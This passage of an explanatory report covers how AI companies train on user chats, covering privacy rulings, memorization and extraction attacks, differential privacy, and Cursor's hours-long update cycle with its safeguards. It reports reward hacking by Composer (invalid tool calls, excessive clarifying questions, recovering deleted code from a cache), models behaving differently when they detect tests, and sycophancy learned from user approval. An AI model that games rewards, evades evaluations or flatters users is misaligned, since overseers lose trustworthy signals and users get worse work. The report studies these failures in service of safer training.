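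There are other exceptions. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a program for sensitive cybersecurity work, even when the user has turned training off. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company keeps it for up to two years and may use it to train safety models. At Google, people may review chats for safety even when Keep Activity is off, and deleting a chat after review doesn't delete the reviewed copy.

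Of the four companies, Meta restricts its use of conversations the least. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out of training. Meta says it won't use deleted conversations in future training. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) found that Facebook's December 2025 policy covers prompts, answers and feedback. Google, by contrast, says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads.

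In May 2026, Meta introduced Incognito Chat on WhatsApp. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, the model processes messages in a protected part of Meta's servers that the company's engineers and logging systems can't access. By default, the messages disappear after the session. This protects users much more than a promise not to train on their chats, but it also prevents Meta from searching those chats for failures.

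### Three privacy cases

In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator ruled on the startup Scatter Lab's use of private conversations to train a chatbot. The company had built the chatbot, Lee Luda, from about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages and given it the persona of a 20-year-old woman. About 600,000 people had uploaded the messages to Scatter Lab's other apps, one of which analyzed romantic relationships. The company hadn't removed names, phone numbers or addresses before training.

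The apps' privacy policies mentioned the "development of new services", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent. The regulator decided that people who wanted their relationship analyzed couldn't reasonably have expected "new services" to include a chatbot, and fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. Today's chatbot policies are clearer, because they mention training AI models and the data come from conversations with a chatbot. But people who ask a chatbot about a partner or a patient still share information about someone who hasn't agreed, just as each KakaoTalk conversation included someone who may never have used the apps.

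Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train models. ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April, after OpenAI added clearer information, a way to object to training and an age check. In December 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

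In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national regulators, accepted in an opinion that a company can sometimes train AI models on personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest". The company has to show that the interest is lawful, that it needs the data, and that people's rights don't outweigh the interest. That last judgment depends partly on how people could reasonably expect their data to be used. Google relies on legitimate interest when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models in Europe.

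Under the same opinion, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't decide individual cases, so the outcome depends largely on what people can extract from the particular model.

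### What stays in the weights

A model can memorize passages from its training data and reproduce them. This is more likely if a passage appears often in the data or is very unusual. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered 604 memorized passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. Some of these passages had appeared in only one document. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, and about $200 worth of queries produced over 10,000 memorized passages.

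Both attacks recovered web text, not users' chats. The risk for chats depends on how a company trains on them. Training a chatbot to imitate answers that users liked makes it more likely to repeat their exact wording, whereas a reward model gives the chatbot only a score. Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested this with code in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). Models were much less likely to memorize examples used for the reward model and reinforcement learning than examples they were trained to imitate. However, reinforcement learning usually didn't remove what a model had already memorized.

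Deleting a conversation from a company's servers doesn't remove its influence from the weights. Anthropic tells users that a deleted chat won't be used in future training but remains in models that have already been trained. Subtracting the conversation's contribution doesn't work, because every later training step started from weights that the conversation had already changed. Removing its influence exactly requires returning to a checkpoint from before the model trained on it and repeating the training without it, which takes far too much compute to do for each request. The conversation may also have shaped a reward model, or answers that another model rewrote from it, and these would have to be removed too.

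Training the model to make the unwanted text improbable takes less computation, but it may only hide the information, so that a different prompt or further training brings it back. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they built with it, but none was a large chatbot developer.

### Anonymization and differential privacy

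Personal information is easier to remove before training than after. Among the six companies in the Stanford study, only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats. This prevents a model from memorizing those details, but the rest of a conversation can still identify someone, such as a user who mentions being the only pediatrician on a small island. Contract workers for Meta told reporters that they regularly saw identifiable information in chats, and the reporters identified at least one user.

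Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible models,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S) + \delta$$

The guarantee is stronger when ε is small. If ε is 0.5, including someone's conversation can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Someone who examines the model therefore learns little about whether the conversation was in the training data. To achieve this, developers usually change each training step to

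$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the change to the weights computed from example *i*, and *B* is the number of examples in the step. The minimum limits the size of each change to *C*, so no conversation can have a large effect. The second term adds random noise, scaled by σ, which hides the remaining effect.

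The noise makes models worse. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was trained with such noise from the start, with ε at most 2. Google estimated that it was about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. Limiting each example's effect also makes it harder to learn from rare conversations, including the unusual failures that companies most need to fix.

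The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If ε is 0.5 for each conversation and a user has ten conversations in the data, the combined limit for that user is 5, and *e*<sup>5</sup> is about 148. A company can instead limit the effect of each user, but this requires more noise. Differential privacy doesn't stop staff from reading the original chats, and it is hard to apply to written descriptions like Clio's. Privacy loss also adds up when a company trains on the same people's data repeatedly. By the simplest calculation, twelve updates with an ε of 0.5 each give a total of 6.

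## Updating models within hours, and the safeguards for it

Most companies train a model, test it and leave its weights unchanged until the next release, even if they collect feedback the whole time. Cursor collects feedback, trains, tests and releases a new version several times a day. It did this first for its autocomplete model, Tab, and since early 2026 has done it for its coding agent, Composer. The fastest pace it has reported for Composer is one update every five hours. By comparison, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

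### Tab: when to suggest nothing

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so an autocomplete model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, added a second, very simple model that scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject.

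In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Tab therefore does best to show a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code. Training follows the policy gradient,

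$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what Tab does and *R* is the reward. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in the weights that makes *a* more probable. The reward determines the size and direction of the step. The average is over the current model's own actions, which is why Cursor needs on-policy data for each step.

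The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that people would have rejected.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer edits files and runs commands on the user's behalf. Jackson and colleagues describe this cycle:

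1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.
2. Software in the editor records how users react, which provides billions of tokens of interaction per cycle.
3. Cursor converts the reactions into rewards. It hasn't published the formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on collections of test tasks. These include CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering.
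6. If there are no significant regressions, the new checkpoint goes live and the cycle starts again.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The delay before answers also fell by 10.3%, which alone could have reduced dissatisfaction. Cursor gave no group sizes or margins of error. These metrics also don't show whether the code was secure, since people may keep unchecked code.

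Two engineers explained the method's limits in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, so the signal is much noisier. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, added that users won't give feedback on a model too poor to use. Cursor therefore does most of the training in simulation and uses live feedback to refine the result.

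### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This can happen even if invalid calls never earn a reward. Training makes failed attempts with valid calls less probable, and since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, other answers become more probable, including those with invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

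The second problem was that Composer began asking for clarification to avoid making risky edits, because a bad edit lowered its reward and a question did not. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of answers with edits fell steeply. Engineers noticed the drop and changed the reward, though they didn't publish how.

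In both cases, the model got a better reward by avoiding a judgment than by risking a bad one. Tab's reward works this way on purpose, because a missing autocomplete suggestion barely affects the programmer. An unnecessary question from an agent wastes time, so the reward has to penalize it. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. Composer then maximizes its expected reward by asking whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. If a question earns −0.4 instead, asking is better only when the chance is below 30%.

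### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from recording reactions to calculating rewards may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "becomes a bug report" for the engineers.

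Cursor's examples only partly support this argument. Engineers found the excessive questions by monitoring the edit rate, and the post doesn't mention complaints from users. Users could probably tell that broken tool calls weren't helping them, but their reactions couldn't affect training while Cursor was discarding the examples with those calls. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which isn't true when reward hacking occurs.

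Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, it recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools. In a real project, someone who has lost a function might be glad to get it back from a cache. Live training avoids some hacks of this kind because the user's task isn't an artificial puzzle. Cassano also argued for realistic training because models sometimes recognize a fake environment and behave differently in it.

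The claim is most convincing for failures that users notice quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A user is likely to complain within that hour if the program won't start, but if someone finds a security hole a month later, training has already rewarded the edit that introduced it. The claim is weaker for general chatbots, since ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, which would make feedback less frequent but let users judge a finished result.

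### Other systems that keep learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for agents as using experience and feedback to update the model's weights, the stored state of the software around it, or both. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights of OpenClaw, a personal agent, while people use it. A judge model reads the user's next message and scores the previous answer +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system then compares the probability of each token with and without the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, but limits the difference in log-probability to between −1 and 1, so a difference of −3 counts as −1. This limit keeps one strange hint from changing the model too much.

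The researchers tested this on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model met a user's wishes from its first answer, three times in a row:

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
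|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes from Mem0, with fixed weights | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training was faster than stored notes when users shared a model, but with separate models there was practically no difference. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete. The test counted grading as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!". A model trained on such signals from many users could easily become wordy and flattering for everyone.

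*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores recent conversations, trains a LoRA adapter on them and loads it into the running model. The system trained a model to follow complicated rules while another model kept adapting its tactics to talk it into breaking them. After 100 scenarios, the best training method had raised the success rate from 27% to 75%. Putting earlier examples in the prompt instead of training on them gave 24%. With another training method, reusing each conversation for up to 25 updates helped, but allowing 50 made training collapse because the model had changed too much since those conversations.

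An automatic checker supplied the rewards in CLaaS, so the experiment doesn't show that user feedback would work as well. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the model could have lost other skills, or some of its safety training, without affecting the results.

There is less public information about newer products. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX has bought Cursor for $60 billion. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" by early December 2026. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first model that SpaceX's AI unit trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). None of this shows that the Grok chatbot learns from users' reactions within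 hours.

### Safeguards during training

In its account of Composer, Cursor mentions performance tests and monitoring, but not safety tests, KL limits or held-out raters. Developers can also apply safeguards earlier, to the feedback itself.

Filtering removes spam, hostile users and ambiguous signals. GitHub, for example, used language models to remove ambiguous samples when training Copilot's edit suggestions. A company can also wait for more evidence before acting on a report. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, tested this on a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an agent's actions. The guardrail's weights stay fixed, but the system turns users' reports of mistakes into written rules. It applies a general rule only if its confidence in the rule is high enough:

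$$\text{confidence} = Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big)$$

Here *s* is the number of cases that support the rule, *c* is the number that contradict it, and *Q*<sub>δ</sub> is a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, set so that the true accuracy has only a probability δ of being lower. With δ at 5%, a rule with no contradictions gets a confidence of 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.87 after 20. In simulated use, the method stayed reliable even when 20% of the users' labels were wrong.

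Filtering doesn't correct mistakes that most users share. Composer's broken tool calls show that discarding examples can give a model a new way to cheat. Delaying new data to check it for poisoning is hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

Limiting the weight of user rewards keeps approval from overwhelming accuracy and safety. The best evidence is Meta's experiment with hearts, in which the lower weight harmed helpfulness less but still taught the model to say goodbye too often. A low weight slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Even at a fixed weight, user approval can gain influence if another change weakens the rewards that balance it, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

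The effect of a KL penalty in continual training depends on which model serves as the reference. If the company compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, small changes can add up quickly. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so after 100 equal steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.0001, the model's divergence from its starting point is about 1, rather than the 0.01 obtained by adding the steps. A fixed reference prevents this, but it also limits how much the model can learn.

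The penalty is also averaged over prompts, so a divergence of 5 on one prompt in 1,000 adds only 0.005. A model could therefore change drastically for a few vulnerable users while barely raising the penalty. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for limiting changes in general. In one of their experiments, half of the answers eventually ran on until the system cut them off. Limiting the log-probability differences reduced this to a fifth. This shows that such limits can make training more stable, but it doesn't show that they prevent harm.

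Held-out raters, whose judgments never enter training, can notice when the reward rises but the answers get worse. The OpenAI staff who found the April 2025 update slightly off played this role. Raters miss errors they can't recognize, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. They are also slow, so a company that updates its model every few hours can have them check only some checkpoints. If the company then picks the checkpoint they like best, it is also optimizing for their approval.

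### Safeguards at release and afterwards

Behavior tests can block a checkpoint that gives bad answers to chosen prompts, but only if someone has written a test for the failure. OpenAI had not written one for sycophancy in April 2025. The company also has to act on the results, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it did worse on the self-harm test. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, standard tests did not detect harmful behavior directed at only a few users.

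Frequent updates also let small losses add up quickly. If a model passes 95% of 1,000 test prompts, its score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so nobody would notice a drop of 0.1 points in a single update. After 50 such updates, or about ten days at Composer's fastest pace, the model would pass only 90%. The company should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one.

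A staged rollout gives the new model to a small share of users first, which limits how many people a sudden failure affects. Meta's seven-day tests show that live comparisons can also reveal problems that a reward model misses. But Cursor could produce 33 Composer checkpoints in seven days, so it can't test each one for that long. It could keep a small group of users on an old version and compare them with users on the current one. That would measure the combined effect of many updates without identifying which one caused a problem. RLinf suggests training on live feedback for a while, then running an A/B test before putting the result into production.

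Drift alarms warn engineers when the deployed model's behavior changes. The fall in Composer's edit rate is good evidence that these alarms can work. But they only cover behavior that engineers thought to measure, and sensitive alarms go off too often. With 20 metrics, five updates a day and a 5% false-alarm rate for each comparison, engineers would get about five false alarms a day. With stricter thresholds, they would get fewer false alarms but miss smaller changes.

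Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o. Composer's infrastructure should allow a faster rollback. The engineers who spoke to Sequoia Capital said it can usually send new weights to servers around the world in under a minute, followed by a pause of about 30 seconds to load them. Rollback can't undo the effects of advice that users have already followed. A company also has to remove feedback collected from the bad checkpoint, or the next update may reinforce the same behavior.

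### Do safety evaluations expire?

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), published in January, argues that a test result is valid only while the model's weights stay the same. Its example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests before release, but over six months it could change in several ways:

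- It learns about hacking techniques from legitimate conversations with security researchers.
- Users who object to a refusal often have good reasons and are satisfied when CodeBot gives in, so it gradually refuses less.
- It learns to recognize the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and answers them more cautiously.

New training can also overwrite safety training, because both change the same weights.

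These are thought experiments, but there is some evidence for the second. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions, and it usually scored a harmful answer above a proper refusal until the researchers corrected the labels.

The article proposes four responses:

| Proposal | What it involves | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drift bounds | A new evaluation if the model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested | An average distance can hide large changes for a few users |
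| Update logs | A detailed record of what the model learned from use | The logs may contain private conversations |
| Separate components | One part of the model keeps safety behavior stable while another learns | The learning part may still weaken refusals |
| Continuous certification | Regulators monitor the model in real time | If test conversations enter the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests |

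It also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals are still intact. This could reveal damage before it shows in the model's answers, but the article acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature tools for tracking these mechanisms through training.

In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale was still far off for the most advanced models. Cursor's system also differs from CodeBot because each Composer checkpoint stays fixed while people use it and goes through Cursor's tests before release. The argument applies more directly to outside evaluators, because Composer could advance by 67 checkpoints during a two-week evaluation.

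Keeping the weights fixed doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that learn from deployment feedback by storing what they learn outside the model, in a form that other models can also use. The article treats stored information as a much smaller risk, because a company can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But notes about a user can make a chatbot more sycophantic, so tests without those notes can also be misleading.

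One reply to the Oxford argument is that frequent small updates are easier to reverse than rare large ones. This is true if the newest update causes an obvious failure, since reverting it loses only a few hours of training. Small updates also make the cause of a problem easier to find. A month at Composer's fastest pace produces 144 checkpoints. If the company keeps them all and the problem persists once it appears, engineers could find the first bad checkpoint in about eight tests by repeatedly halving the range.

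A problem that began weeks ago is much harder to reverse, even if each update was small. Every later update started from the affected weights, so returning to a good checkpoint also discards everything the model has learned since. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 and settled for GG, although that version was also sycophantic. An adapter like the one in CLaaS is easier to remove because the original model's weights haven't changed, but removing it also discards all its improvements.
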